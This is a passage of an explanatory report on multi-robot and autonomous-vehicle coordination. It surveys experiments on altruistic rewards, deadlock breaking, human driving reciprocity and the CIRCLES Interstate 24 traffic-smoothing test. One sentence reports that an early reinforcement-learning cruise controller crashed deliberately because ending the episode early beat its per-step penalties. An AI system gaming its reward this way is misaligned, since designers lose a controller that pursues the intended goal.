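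Suppose a robot gets twice its private value for going first and its private value for going second. Robot 1's private value is 3 and robot 2's is 2.

| Order | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 first | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Robot 2 first | 3 | 4 | 7 |

If both bid honestly, robot 1 goes first and pays for the delay it causes. Robot 2 loses 4 − 2 = 2 by going second, so robot 1 pays 2 and keeps 4, which is more than the 3 it would get by going second. If robot 2 exaggerated its bid to go first, it would have to pay 3 and would keep only 1, instead of the 2 it would get by bidding honestly.

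This argument for honesty only works if payments are based on the real bids. In the actual system, robots can't see one another's bids, so the method calculates payments using random numbers in their place. If the number standing in for robot 1's bid were 1, robot 2 could exaggerate, pay only 1 and keep 3. The experiments tested whether the robots got through, but didn't test whether an owner could gain by bidding dishonestly.

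Each robot's place in the order sets its speed limit. The first robot may drive at full speed, the second at half speed and the third at a third. With a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and a doorway 1.8 metres away, the robots would arrive after 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6 seconds if they started at their speed limits, so they form a queue without any robot having to stop.

Chandra and colleagues tested this in a 3 by 3 metre area with small racing cars, a wheeled robot called Jackal and a four-legged one called Spot, using at most three robots at a time. The doorway was about half a metre wide. Without an order, the robots collided or got stuck every time. With an order, two cars got through the doorway at three of five combinations of speeds, the ones close to the 1, 1/2 rule. Tests at an intersection gave a similar result. The tests were small, but unlike the SYLPH test, they compared real robots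 with and without the key part of the method.

All the robots in the doorway tests started on the same side, so they had to queue but didn't have to back out for one another. The speed rule alone would not resolve a head-on meeting. Suppose two robots start 1.8 metres from opposite ends of a 5-metre corridor, one driving at 1.5 metres per second and the other at 0.75. They would meet after 3.8 seconds, with the slower one about a metre inside, so it would have to reverse unless it had waited outside.

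The researchers also ran simulations with three to ten robots and compared their method with learned policies.

| Method | Success at a doorway | Success at an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| CADRL, a learned collision-avoidance policy | 32% | 20% |
| Learned policy with a reward for queueing | 44% | 56% |
| Conventional planner without an order | 4% | 16% |
| Conventional planner with an order | 76% | 96% |

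The conventional planner did worse than CADRL until it was given a sequence for the robots to follow. A reward for queueing also helped the robots trained with reinforcement learning. With a different formula for limiting the speed of robots later in the sequence, the best method's success rate fell to 48% at the doorway and 44% at the intersection.

Such comparisons depend heavily on the test, and a success rate alone can hide large differences between methods. In results that Chandra and colleagues published with their survey, CADRL and two methods that don't rely on learning succeeded in every run at a doorway, in a hallway and at an intersection. But in the hallway, CADRL's robots strayed 0.81 units from their ideal paths, compared with 0.03 for IMPC-DR, a planner that looks ahead for possible deadlocks. IMPC-DR also got robots through more than five times as fast.

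### Breaking deadlocks without changing the reward

If the robots have one owner, another option is to leave their rewards alone and intervene only when they get stuck. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulation in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*. Their robots normally follow a learned policy that rewards each one for progress and penalises collisions. A monitor detects when robots have slowed down together, stopped reaching the next point on their route or come close to colliding. A planner then calculates a joint plan for a small area around them, in which robots move aside and swap places. The robots follow this plan using the same learned policy, then return to normal. The planner can always find a solution if one exists and each connected part of the area has at least two empty cells.

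The table shows how often every robot reached its goal. The doorway and the corridor were both 1.5 metres wide, and the corridor was 5 metres long.

| Robots | Doorway, policy alone | Doorway, with joint plans | Corridor, policy alone | Corridor, with joint plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| 6 | 48% | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 39% | 95% | 0% | 100% |

The policy was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the joint plans. The exact percentages are less certain, because Wang and colleagues report 100 runs per setting but give figures such as 15.63%, which can't come from 100 runs. But the difference in the corridor is too large for this to matter much. It shows that robots can get past each other when they meet head-on without altruism in their rewards, as long as something gives them a shared plan.

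Other recent methods combine learning with a separate way to resolve deadlocks. In *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, if a robot returns to a position it occupied a step or two earlier without reaching its goal, the planner uses a standard rule for that robot instead of the neural network's output. *PC2P* (2026) identifies groups of stuck robots and uses an expert planner on a small local map to guide them out. *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (2025) trains robots to choose how they will pass around one another, while a conventional controller drives them. In its tests, physical robots performed almost as well as in simulation, but they received one another's current states directly instead of sensing them.

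These designs fit the advice in the social mini-games survey. Chandra and colleagues argue that learned policies need a safety layer to prevent collisions and some built-in way to break symmetry. They also recommend preventing deadlocks rather than resolving them afterwards, and adjusting a robot's speed rather than its path where possible. Wang and colleagues' method instead mostly waits for robots to get stuck and then moves some of them aside. In a one-lane corridor, though, changing speed is enough only if a robot slows down before it enters.

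Learned planners have also improved by copying good solutions instead of learning from rewards. *MAPF-GPT* (2024) tested planners on small puzzles with narrow corridors and dead ends, where one robot often has to pull into a gap to let another pass. As the number of robots rose from two to four, the success rate fell from 91% to 54% for DCC and from 95% to 76% for SCRIMP, the two learned planners that SYLPH had beaten. The largest version of MAPF-GPT, which imitates an expert planner, did better than both. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced a version with about a fiftieth as many parameters that did significantly better in mazes and warehouses, although SCRIMP still had the best results in warehouses.

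Central planners have started to use learning too. Wang, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion for Complex and Congested Multi-Agent Path Finding*, trained a network to draft paths for all the robots at once. It produces four drafts, and LNS2 repairs the collisions in each. Across 20 congested simulated settings, this solved an average of 95.8% of problems, 9.6 percentage points more than the next best method. The network trained with at most 96 robots but still worked with 312. A company that controls its whole fleet and knows every robot's position can therefore plan who gives way. Learned altruism is more useful where robots must decide for themselves, but SYLPH has not yet been shown to work without complete information about the other robots.

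## Do cars rewarded for other drivers' progress improve traffic?

When a car on a highway slows down to let another car merge from a ramp, it loses a little time and the merging car gains a lot. A central planner can decide which robot goes first in a warehouse, but no planner controls the people who share the road with automated cars. Some researchers have therefore trained cars on rewards that count other drivers' progress. In simulation, this usually lets more cars get through safely, although better learning algorithms have sometimes helped more. Almost all the traffic results in this section are simulated, and the evidence on human behaviour comes from an experiment in which 300 people drove small robotic cars over the internet.

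### What a merge costs, and whom

Suppose slowing down delays the highway car by 2 seconds and saves the merging car 10. If every driver is sometimes on the highway and sometimes on the ramp, this is the donation game from the second section, with c = 2 and b = 10. Everyone does better if everyone yields, but in any single merge the highway car only loses time. For a highway car with SVO angle φ, yielding is the better choice when tan φ is above 2/10, which means φ is above about 11°.

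If three cars behind the yielding car also lose 2 seconds each, the other cars' total gain falls from 10 seconds to 4, and yielding requires an angle of about 27°. With six cars behind, the other cars lose 2 seconds overall, so yielding slows traffic. A reward that counted only the merging car would still favour yielding. The designer therefore has to decide which other cars to include in the reward, as well as how much weight to give them.

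Schwarting and colleagues (2019) brought social value orientation (SVO) into robotics with *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, which used it to predict what human drivers would do. Later researchers built SVO into the rewards of automated cars.

### Separate weights for machines and people

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, use a second angle, θ, to divide the weight on others into two parts:

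cos φ·own + sin φ·(sin θ·other automated cars + cos θ·human drivers)

Cooperation is the weight on other automated cars, and sympathy is the weight on human drivers. At θ = 90° the reward ignores human drivers, and at 45° it treats both groups equally. The distinction matters because all the automated cars run the same policy, so they help one another in return, while a human driver may not return the help. The part of the reward for human drivers counts things such as their speed, with less weight on those farther away, and includes a bonus when a human-driven car merges successfully.

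The simulated highway had four automated cars and 20 human-driven ones, which followed standard traffic models. Toghi and colleagues designed the merge so that no automated car could open a gap alone. They compared runs in which only the car nearest the merge was altruistic with runs in which all four were:

| Altruistic cars | Merge failed | Run included a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
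| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

When all the automated cars were selfish, human-driven cars failed to merge in most runs. Making the automated cars altruistic increased the average distance travelled by both automated and human-driven cars, even though some had to slow down. In one example, the car nearest the ramp braked and moved left to make room. It then came up behind a slower car, so it moved back to the right and sped up.

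In *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), the merging car typically travelled about 220 metres when the other cars were selfish (0°) and about 450 metres when they were altruistic (45°).

The falls in crashes and failed merges are largely the same result, because cars in the main simulation could not stop, and a car that failed to merge hit a barrier at the end of the ramp. Real drivers can usually brake and wait, so many of these crashes would be delays instead.

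The merge bonus also makes the comparison less informative. Toghi and colleagues report that it had about ten times the influence of the other parts of the reward and dominated training. Selfish cars received no bonus for letting someone else in, so the experiment mostly compares cars that are rewarded for helping with a merge to cars that are not. It is weaker evidence that a general weight on other drivers' progress would produce helpful behaviour in situations without such a bonus.

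The researchers also didn't test one selfish car among three altruistic ones. The selfish car can free ride if three cars are enough for the merge, but if all four are needed, it may get caught in the disruption it causes by refusing to help, as in a Stag Hunt.

In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) varied how altruistic the cars' rewards made them and found that traffic did best somewhere between fully selfish and fully selfless. Cars that gave human drivers a strong weight slowed down and held back everyone behind them until the merge was over. Cars that gave them a weaker weight braked briefly, then sped up and passed the merging car. Both let the merging car in, but the cars with the stronger weight lost more distance by yielding.

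An altruistic reward helps little if a car hasn't learned to drive in unfamiliar conditions, and in the same study, how well cars learned this depended heavily on the design of their neural network. The researchers trained four designs and tested them on starting positions more varied than those in training. The share of runs with a crash ranged from 4.8% for the best design to 78.9% for the worst.

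### How CoPO adjusts the angle

Toghi and colleagues found a good angle by training many sets of cars and comparing them. Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO) adjusts the angle during training instead. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, developed it to simulate realistic traffic, in which drivers are neither permanent teammates nor permanent opponents. It works as follows:

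1. At every step, the program calculates each car's neighbourhood reward, which is the average reward of the cars within 10 metres.
2. Each new car gets an angle between −90° and 90°, drawn at random from a bell curve that starts out centred on 0°.
3. The program estimates two advantages for each action. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected, first for the car itself and then for its neighbours. Training makes an action more likely if cos φ·own advantage + sin φ·neighbours' advantage is positive.
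4. An outer loop shifts and narrows or widens the bell curve to raise the average reward of all the cars on the road.

Suppose yielding has an advantage of −2 for the car and +3 for its neighbours. At φ = 0°, the combined advantage is −2, so the car learns to yield less often. At 45°, it is about 0.7, so the car learns to yield more often. The combined advantage changes sign at about 34°, where tan φ = 2/3.

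The outer loop uses the same kind of calculation as LIO, the payment method from the fifth section. It multiplies the effect of the angle on the policy by the effect of the policy on the group's reward. At 0°, the angle goes up if the policy changes that would help a car's neighbours would also help traffic as a whole, and goes down if they would harm it. In training, the average angle tended to rise gradually from zero.

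Peng and colleagues tested CoPO in five simulated scenes with 10 to 40 cars at the start. A car succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The table shows average success rates over eight training runs:

| Scene | Individual reward | Neighbourhood reward only | CoPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8% | 65.7% | 73.7% |
| Intersection | 60.5% | 66.8% | 79.0% |
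| Tollgate | 82.9% | 57.3% | 86.1% |
| Bottleneck | 72.4% | 71.6% | 79.7% |
| Parking lot | 61.1% | 6.3% | 65.0% |

Cars trained on the average reward of every car on the road had a success rate of 0% in all five scenes. The researchers explain that a car could not connect its own actions with such a broad average, which is an extreme form of the credit assignment problem from the second section.

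CoPO helped most at the intersection, where independent learners rushed into the middle and blocked one another. But altruism may not explain all of that gain. When Peng and colleagues kept the bell curve narrow and centred on 0°, so that cars were selfish on average, success at the intersection was 70.2%, about halfway between independent learning and CoPO. In the other four scenes, this version did worse than independent learning.

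They also tested how the trained cars coped with unfamiliar drivers. When cars following simple driving rules replaced three quarters of the traffic, the success rate was 5 to 44 percentage points higher with CoPO than with independent learning in four of the scenes. In the parking lot, it was lower with CoPO, at 38.5% compared with 49.7%. The test is relevant to mixed traffic, although the rule-based cars were not people and did not adapt.

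### Later methods and a tougher comparison

CoPO's lead shrank in a later test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026). In *COIN*, they retrained CoPO using its published code and compared it with independent learners using two algorithms, PPO and TD3. CoPO is based on PPO, and their own method, COIN, is based on TD3. Each cell below gives the success rate, the collision rate and an efficiency score (the number of cars that succeeded minus the number that failed in a fixed-length run).

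| Method | Intersection | Roundabout | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, PPO | 70.0% / 18.0% / 42.7 | 67.0% / 10.5% / 40.2 | 71.5% / 11.1% / 34.1 |
| CoPO | 75.2% / 16.4% / 49.2 | 69.0% / 11.8% / 43.2 | 70.6% / 10.6% / 30.8 |
| Independent, TD3 | 72.7% / 21.8% / 59.6 | 81.1% / 12.1% / 64.9 | 87.9% / 6.6% / 84.4 |
| COIN | 88.8% / 3.9% / 68.6 | 90.7% / 3.2% / 80.7 | 96.3% / 1.6% / 96.9 |

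CoPO led independent PPO by about 5 percentage points at the intersection, compared with more than 18 in the original study, and had no lead at the bottleneck. Switching selfish cars from PPO to TD3 raised success by 14 points at the roundabout and 16 at the bottleneck, far more than CoPO's weighting of neighbours' rewards did.

COIN still did much better than selfish TD3 cars, especially at avoiding collisions. It trains each car on its own return plus the average reward of all the cars. To help with credit assignment, it also estimates the group's return without using the car's own action, and subtracts this estimate. This resembles the difference reward, except that a neural network estimates the subtracted term.

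Adding the group's reward improved success only when the network could estimate how each car affected the others. COIN's network has one part that models how pairs of cars affect each other and another that models the whole group. When Zhang and colleagues removed both parts, success fell to 67.6% at the intersection and 80.1% at the roundabout, slightly below the rates for selfish TD3 cars.

Zhang and colleagues also had eight small robots follow paths from COIN in a mock intersection, alongside virtual cars. The robots avoided collisions, but the researchers did not test a selfish policy for comparison.

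Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoopDistill*, got good results from a team reward by starting with a conventional planner. The planner decides how each automated car speeds up or slows down on a fixed path. A learned policy then proposes changes to the cars' speeds and paths, and its reward depends on getting every vehicle through. The system simulates both plans before acting, and uses the learned plan only if no automated car collides in the simulation and progress is about as good as under the planner's plan, or better.

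The researchers tested this in traffic where anywhere from none to three quarters of the cars were driven by humans. They counted a run as a success only if every vehicle got through safely.

| Scene | Success, planner alone | Success, CoopDistill | Average delay, planner alone | Average delay, CoopDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 86.9% | 100% | 13.7 s | 10.3 s |
| Roundabout | 71.7% | 98.8% | 30.0 s | 21.8 s |
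| Intersection | 86.9% | 89.0% | 11.5 s | 10.6 s |

No automated car collided in any of these runs. The scenes had only six to twelve vehicles, and the planner already handled many of them, which probably made the team reward much easier to learn from than in the CoPO experiment. Because each action was checked first, safety did not depend on the reward alone.

Rewarding a car for other drivers' progress can affect its route as well as how it drives. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) adds a car's effect on other vehicles to its reward for choosing a route. With this reward, simulated cars reached the best overall division of traffic sooner. On a model of a real road network, both total and individual travel times fell. This reward addresses the problem in the short-cut example from the first section.

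### What driving assistance did to reciprocity

Human drivers in these simulations follow fixed rules or models, so they cannot change their habits when the cars around them become more considerate. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied how people adapt to automation by having 150 pairs of participants drive robotic cars remotely using onboard cameras.

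The two cars started at opposite ends of a single road. Each driver could earn up to $1.50 per round by reaching the other end quickly, but a car that left the road to let the other pass lost 75% of its speed. Each pair played ten rounds, so partners could take turns giving way. In some pairs, both cars braked automatically when they got close to each other, while in others both swerved automatically at the last moment. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!"

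Without assistance or messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds. Automatic braking raised this to 48.6%, while automatic steering reduced it to 4.7%. The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns:

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
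| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave drivers time to decide who should go, while automatic steering removed the need to decide. The researchers also estimated each driver's SVO angle from their driving. The share of behaviour within 2.5° of pure selfishness rose from 13.6% without assistance to 79.3% with automatic steering.

To see why, suppose two drivers are in a version of Chicken. A driver earns 10 by going straight while the other swerves, 6 by swerving, and nothing if both go straight and collide. If automatic steering prevents the collision and leaves both drivers with 7, going straight is better whatever the other driver does. Taking turns going straight would still earn them more, an average of 8 each. But if the automatic swerve left both with 9, they would have no reason to take turns.

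The results more closely resembled the second case. Drivers with automatic steering earned more than those in any other condition, and even more than pairs that successfully took turns. Among pairs that could send messages, average earnings per round rose from $0.558 without assistance to $0.654 with it. Losing reciprocity therefore did not cost these drivers money, and their behaviour was a sensible response to the changed game.

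Two other results are more troubling. When cars had both kinds of assistance, an automatic swerve delayed a car more than a voluntary one, so pairs could have earned the most by taking turns. They rarely did, even with messages. In another test, 15 pairs had automatic steering for five rounds and then lost it. They did not start giving way significantly more often in the remaining five rounds, so the habits they formed with the system lasted at least that long.

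### Do drivers exploit cars that always yield?

With the payoffs above, a driver who refuses to swerve earns 10 if the other car yields and nothing if it does not. Swerving always earns 6, so refusing is the better choice if the other car yields more than 60% of the time. But a real crash is far worse than earning nothing. If the payoff for a crash is −90, refusing is better only when the other car yields more than 96% of the time. Drivers therefore have little reason to push in when a car yields often but unpredictably, but they can do so without risk if it always yields.

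Some evidence suggests that people would take advantage of this. In the experiment by Shirado and colleagues, drivers with automatic steering and no messages drove faster and stayed on the road until the warning 97% of the time, compared with about 70% for drivers without assistance. Similarly, the simulated learner in the third section whose partners never punished defection learned to always defect.

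Other evidence points the other way. Automatic braking also made the other car more cautious, but people gave way more often. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) estimated payoffs from recordings of real lane changes and found that some of them were social dilemmas. In simulations based on those payoffs, where drivers learned from repeated encounters, cooperation still grew over time among both automated and human-driven cars, whatever the mix of traffic. Because these drivers were simulated, the result may not hold for real ones.

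Neither kind of evidence settles the question. In the remote-driving experiment, both people had the same assistance and knew that a person controlled the other car. Drivers might treat an empty automated car with less consideration, or they might not notice it was automated. A direct test would have drivers repeatedly meet cars that always yield, cars that yield only when it is their turn, and cars that yield at random, and measure whether the drivers start pushing in.

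Making automated cars more selfish would not necessarily prevent other drivers from exploiting them. Any acceptable automated car has to brake when another driver cuts in front of it, regardless of how much it is rewarded for other people's progress. A driver who knows this can push in ahead of a selfish car as well as an altruistic one.

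## What did 100 cars with learned controllers on a public highway show?

A car can help the dozens of drivers behind it by keeping a steadier speed. In November 2022, researchers tried this with about 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. They had trained the cars' controllers in simulation, with a reward that penalized fuel use by the traffic behind. On the highway, traffic close behind these cars was slower and steadier than traffic farther back, but the researchers could not establish from the test how much of that difference the cars caused.

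### How one car can smooth a wave

Dense traffic often stops and starts for no visible reason. One driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and eventually somebody has to stop. This creates a stop-and-go wave, which travels backwards along the road while the cars drive forwards through it. The repeated braking and accelerating wastes fuel.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. Stop-and-go waves formed even without junctions or lane changes, and a single car with a hand-designed controller damped them. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that fuel use fell by 43% in one ring-road experiment, and that the wave came back when a human took over the controlled car.

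A car needs spare room ahead to smooth a wave. Suppose the car in front is driving at 10 metres per second, stops for 10 seconds and then drives on at the same speed. A car with 50 metres to spare can roll at 5 metres per second for 20 seconds instead of stopping. Both cars cover 100 metres in that time, so the second one ends up no farther behind, and the drivers following it only have to slow down.

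Leaving the spare 50 metres delays the smoothing car once, by 5 seconds. Other drivers may also move into the gap. If each cut-in delays the car by 2 seconds, ten add 20 seconds to its trip. Everyone behind gets a smoother ride whether or not they leave a gap themselves, so smoothing resembles a public good that drivers can free ride on.

Smoothing traffic waves differs from cleaning the river in Cleanup because the smoothing car saves fuel too. In the simulations for the Nashville test, it often saved more than the average car behind it. A driver who cared only about fuel might smooth waves willingly, but one who cared about time or their place in the queue would not.

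### Training one car at a time

CIRCLES, a consortium led by universities and funded partly by the US Department of Energy, ran the test. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how its researchers trained the controller. They first recorded human drivers on the same highway. In a single-lane simulation, a lead car then replayed one of these recordings. One automated car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind.

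The simulated drivers followed a standard formula in which they sped up towards a preferred speed and slowed down when the gap ahead got too short. The researchers chose settings that made waves grow from car to car at low speeds. With calmer drivers, the waves would have died out and the automated car would have had nothing to learn.

Each automated car therefore trained without other learners around it, which avoids the problem described in the first section, where the environment keeps changing as others learn. All the cars in the test ran fixed policies and didn't communicate directly with one another. The test shows what happens when a designer builds consideration for others into a policy, but not whether cars that learn side by side would come to cooperate.

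The deployed policy controlled the car through its adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. Many times a second, the policy chose a speed setting and one of three gap settings, roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. Its inputs included the car's speed, its recent accelerations, the current settings and whether another car was within about 80 metres. It did not use the exact distance to that car, which allowed it to run on more types of vehicle. The cruise control still used its own sensors to keep a safe distance, and a human driver sat at the wheel.

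A car's own sensors can't detect a jam a kilometre ahead, so a central computer called the speed planner sent each car a target speed. The planner used average traffic speeds for stretches of road 500 to 800 metres long, but this data arrived about three minutes late. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, it also used data from the test cars. At low speeds, the policy also received the target speeds for points 200, 500 and 1,000 metres ahead.

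### A reward mostly about other drivers' fuel

The reward at each step was

r = 1 − c₁·a² − c₂·(v − v\*)² − c₃·(average fuel use of the 25 cars) − c₄·(1 if the gap is out of range, otherwise 0)

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed, v\* the planner's target speed, and c₁ to c₄ are fixed weights. The 25 cars are the automated one and the 24 simulated drivers behind it.

| Term | Effect | Whom it serves |
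|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same reward at every step | Nobody directly, but it gives the car a reason to keep driving |
| Acceleration | Discourages hard braking and speeding up | The people in the car, and indirectly those behind |
| Target speed | Keeps the car close to the planner's speed | The traffic |
| Fuel | Discourages waste by any of the 25 cars | The traffic, with the car itself as one part in 25 |
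| Gap | Discourages following too closely or too far back | Both |

The fuel term works like a team reward. It corresponds to an SVO angle (see the third section) of about 88°, because giving a car the same weight as each of 24 others means tan φ = 24. No term directly rewards arriving sooner, and speed affects the reward only through the planner's target, the gap limit and fuel use.

Jang and colleagues went through five versions of the controller. Fuel results are gains in miles per gallon over simulated human driving.

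| Version | Main change to the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid further penalties, and left huge gaps |
| 2 | Adds 1 per step and a penalty for gaps out of range | Crashes continued, and most controllers wasted fuel |
| 3 | Counts the fuel of all 25 cars | No crashes; 27% better for the car and 20% for all |
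| 4 | Adds a small penalty for larger gaps | Reasonable gaps; 27% better for the car and 23% for all |
| 5 (deployed) | Drops that penalty and adds the planner's target speed | Reasonable gaps; 23% better for all |

The crashes in version 1 happened because every step brought a penalty, so ending the run early could produce a higher return than driving well. Stopping completely would also save fuel, so a fuel reward needs a limit on the gap to the car ahead.

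In version 2, even the controllers that saved fuel for the automated car did not reduce the group's fuel use. Counting other drivers' fuel in the reward seems to have fixed this in version 3, but it may not be the only cause, because the researchers also made version 3 plan further ahead and gave it a record of the leading car's recent speeds.

An earlier test suggests the opposite. In *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data*, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2022) used a reward of the same form as version 2, counting only the car's own fuel. In simulation, the car used 16% less fuel and the five drivers behind it averaged 10% less. The researchers had also tried rewarding the whole group's fuel savings, but rewarding only the car's own worked better. That would make sense if the same steady driving saves fuel for everyone, because the car's own savings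 are much easier to detect than those of the drivers behind it.

Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues put this controller on four Toyotas, which drove in a line with seven human-driven cars on Interstate 24 in August 2021. *From Sim to Real* reports that the cars drove much as they had in simulation, but there was little congestion that day. The researchers did not measure fuel savings on the road. When they replayed the recorded drives in simulation, the automated car's fuel economy was 8% better than a simulated human driver's, and the fuel economy of the cars behind it improved slightly.

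### Saving fuel or saving time

The controller for the 100 cars combined two learned policies, one for speeds below 60 miles per hour and one for higher speeds. Jang and colleagues tested each policy separately in simulation, with one car in 25 automated. The ranges below cover two versions of the speed planner. Changes are measured against traffic with only simulated human drivers.

| Traffic | Policy | Fuel used per mile | Average speed |
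|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Low-speed | −7% to −8% | +8% to +9% |
| Bottleneck | High-speed | −1% | +3% |
| Shockwave | Low-speed | −18% to −23% | −2% |
| Shockwave | High-speed | +1% to +3% | Almost unchanged |
| Free-flowing | Low-speed | −25% to −29% | −28% to −34% |
| Free-flowing | High-speed | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

At the bottleneck, the low-speed policy saved both fuel and time. In the shockwave, a strong stop-and-go wave, it saved about a fifth of the fuel with very little loss of speed. It saved the most fuel in free-flowing traffic, but only by slowing everyone down, since there were no waves to smooth. A 10-minute trip would have taken 14 or 15 minutes. Few drivers would accept that, so the researchers used the high-speed policy in free-flowing traffic, which saved no fuel but did not slow traffic.

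The combined controller kept most of the benefit in the shockwave, saving 17% to 23%. At the bottleneck, it saved only about 3%, less than half as much as the low-speed policy alone. In another simulation, based on a recording of congested traffic, it improved fuel economy by 9%.

Hand-designed controllers also saved fuel in these tests. In the shockwave, the alternatives listed by Jang and colleagues saved 5% to 15%, less than the low-speed policy. Learning therefore improved the results in simulation, but smoothing traffic doesn't require it.

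Cut-ins can reduce the benefit. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related controller that set the car's acceleration directly. They replayed six recorded drives, again with 4% of cars automated. On the drive with the most stop-and-go traffic, fuel economy improved by 20% without lane changes and by 15% with them. On another drive, lane changes reduced the improvement from 17% to 8%.

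But the drivers who cut in filled road space that the automated cars had left empty, so more cars got through. Larger gaps generally saved more fuel but let fewer cars through. A highway operator would have to decide how much capacity to give up for smoother traffic, and the best choice could change during rush hour.

### A week on Interstate 24

The test ran from November 14 to 18, 2022, during the morning rush hour. The organisers trained 170 drivers, who drove loops of about seven miles in each direction. The learned controller was meant to operate only on the westbound side, where the morning jams form.

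On Monday, more than 80 Nissans ran ordinary adaptive cruise control while five ran the learned controller as a trial. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the highway on Tuesday. More than 80 cars used the learned controller on Wednesday and Thursday, and 100 did on Friday. Other accounts describe a mixed fleet of 100 cars with several kinds of controller. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), for example, one of the 100 ran a hand-designed controller.

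Friday was the only day on which the main fleet ran the learned controller without reported problems. The speed planner's server went down for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. Before these server problems, the software sometimes misjudged which way a car was heading. It checked whether the car's latitude was rising, but small GPS errors could make a stationary westbound car appear to be heading the wrong way. The controller could then switch off in stopped traffic, where it was most needed. The researchers fixed this by matching several recent positions to a map of the road.

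*Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* presents the planning as a guide for other large experiments in live traffic. These faults support the case for such a guide, because a good reward cannot help if the software turns the policy off or doesn't give it the target speed it learned to follow.

### What the roadside cameras recorded

A system of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway tracked every vehicle, producing about 600,000 partial trajectories each morning. But Jang and colleagues could not observe the same traffic without the automated cars, and they thought traffic varied too much from day to day for a simple comparison between mornings.

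They instead compared vehicles by their distance from the nearest active automated car ahead, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday to Friday. Vehicles close behind an automated car drove more slowly on average, but their speeds varied less, and their estimated fuel use was lower and less variable. One would expect this pattern if the automated cars were smoothing traffic waves.

Another possible explanation is that measurements taken farther behind automated cars vary more because they mix fast traffic with slow. Suppose vehicles are 15 metres apart in a jam and 60 metres apart in free-flowing traffic. The fifth vehicle behind an automated car is then 75 metres away in the jam, but 300 metres away in free-flowing traffic. Measurements taken close behind automated cars will therefore include more slow traffic, even if those cars have no effect.

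Another comparison partly avoids this problem. The researchers looked at one hour of Friday's traffic and included only vehicles moving slower than 23 metres per second (about 51 miles per hour). They calculated that the spread of speeds and accelerations covered an area about 16% smaller within 300 metres of an automated car than at 300 to 600 metres. This is better evidence of smoothing, but it comes from a single hour, and the slower group still mixes different levels of congestion.

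The fuel result is harder to interpret because the researchers reported the amount of fuel used at each moment. They estimated this for each vehicle from its type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. A slower vehicle can use less fuel per second but more per kilometre. For example, a car that burns 0.8 grams per second at 10 metres per second uses 80 grams per kilometre. If it slows to 8 metres per second and burns 0.7 grams per second, it uses 87.5 grams per kilometre. Lower fuel use per second behind the automated cars is therefore not enough to show that drivers needed less fuel for their trips.

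The estimates also depend on the accuracy of the fuel formulas. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) aimed to check those formulas against measurements from real vehicles. It gives the project's general goal as an energy saving of at least 10%. The highway results do not show whether the test met that goal, and the deployed controller's savings of 3% to 23% come from simulation.

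Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that further analysis could change them. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* project page states much more confidently that the experiment demonstrated that automating about 5% of traffic can smooth waves and reduce fuel use for everyone. The project's final report, *CIRCLES*, puts the local share of automated cars at upwards of 2%, and *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* gives an expected share of 1% to 3%. If those lower figures are right, the highway had a smaller share of automated cars than the main simulations, which probably would have reduced any benefit.

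The evidence for the hand-designed controller is more direct. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* reports that the one car running it dissipated a stop-and-go wave in open traffic. This suggests that smoothing is possible outside a ring road, although this one wave might have faded by itself.

A stronger test would keep all the cars on the road and randomly switch their controllers on and off for periods long enough for waves to form or fade. Comparing the on and off periods over many mornings would separate the controllers' effect from changes in the traffic. If the researchers also recorded the automated cars' travel times and how often other cars cut in front of them, they could measure how much smoothing traffic disadvantaged the people in the automated cars.

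### Learned speed limits on the same highway

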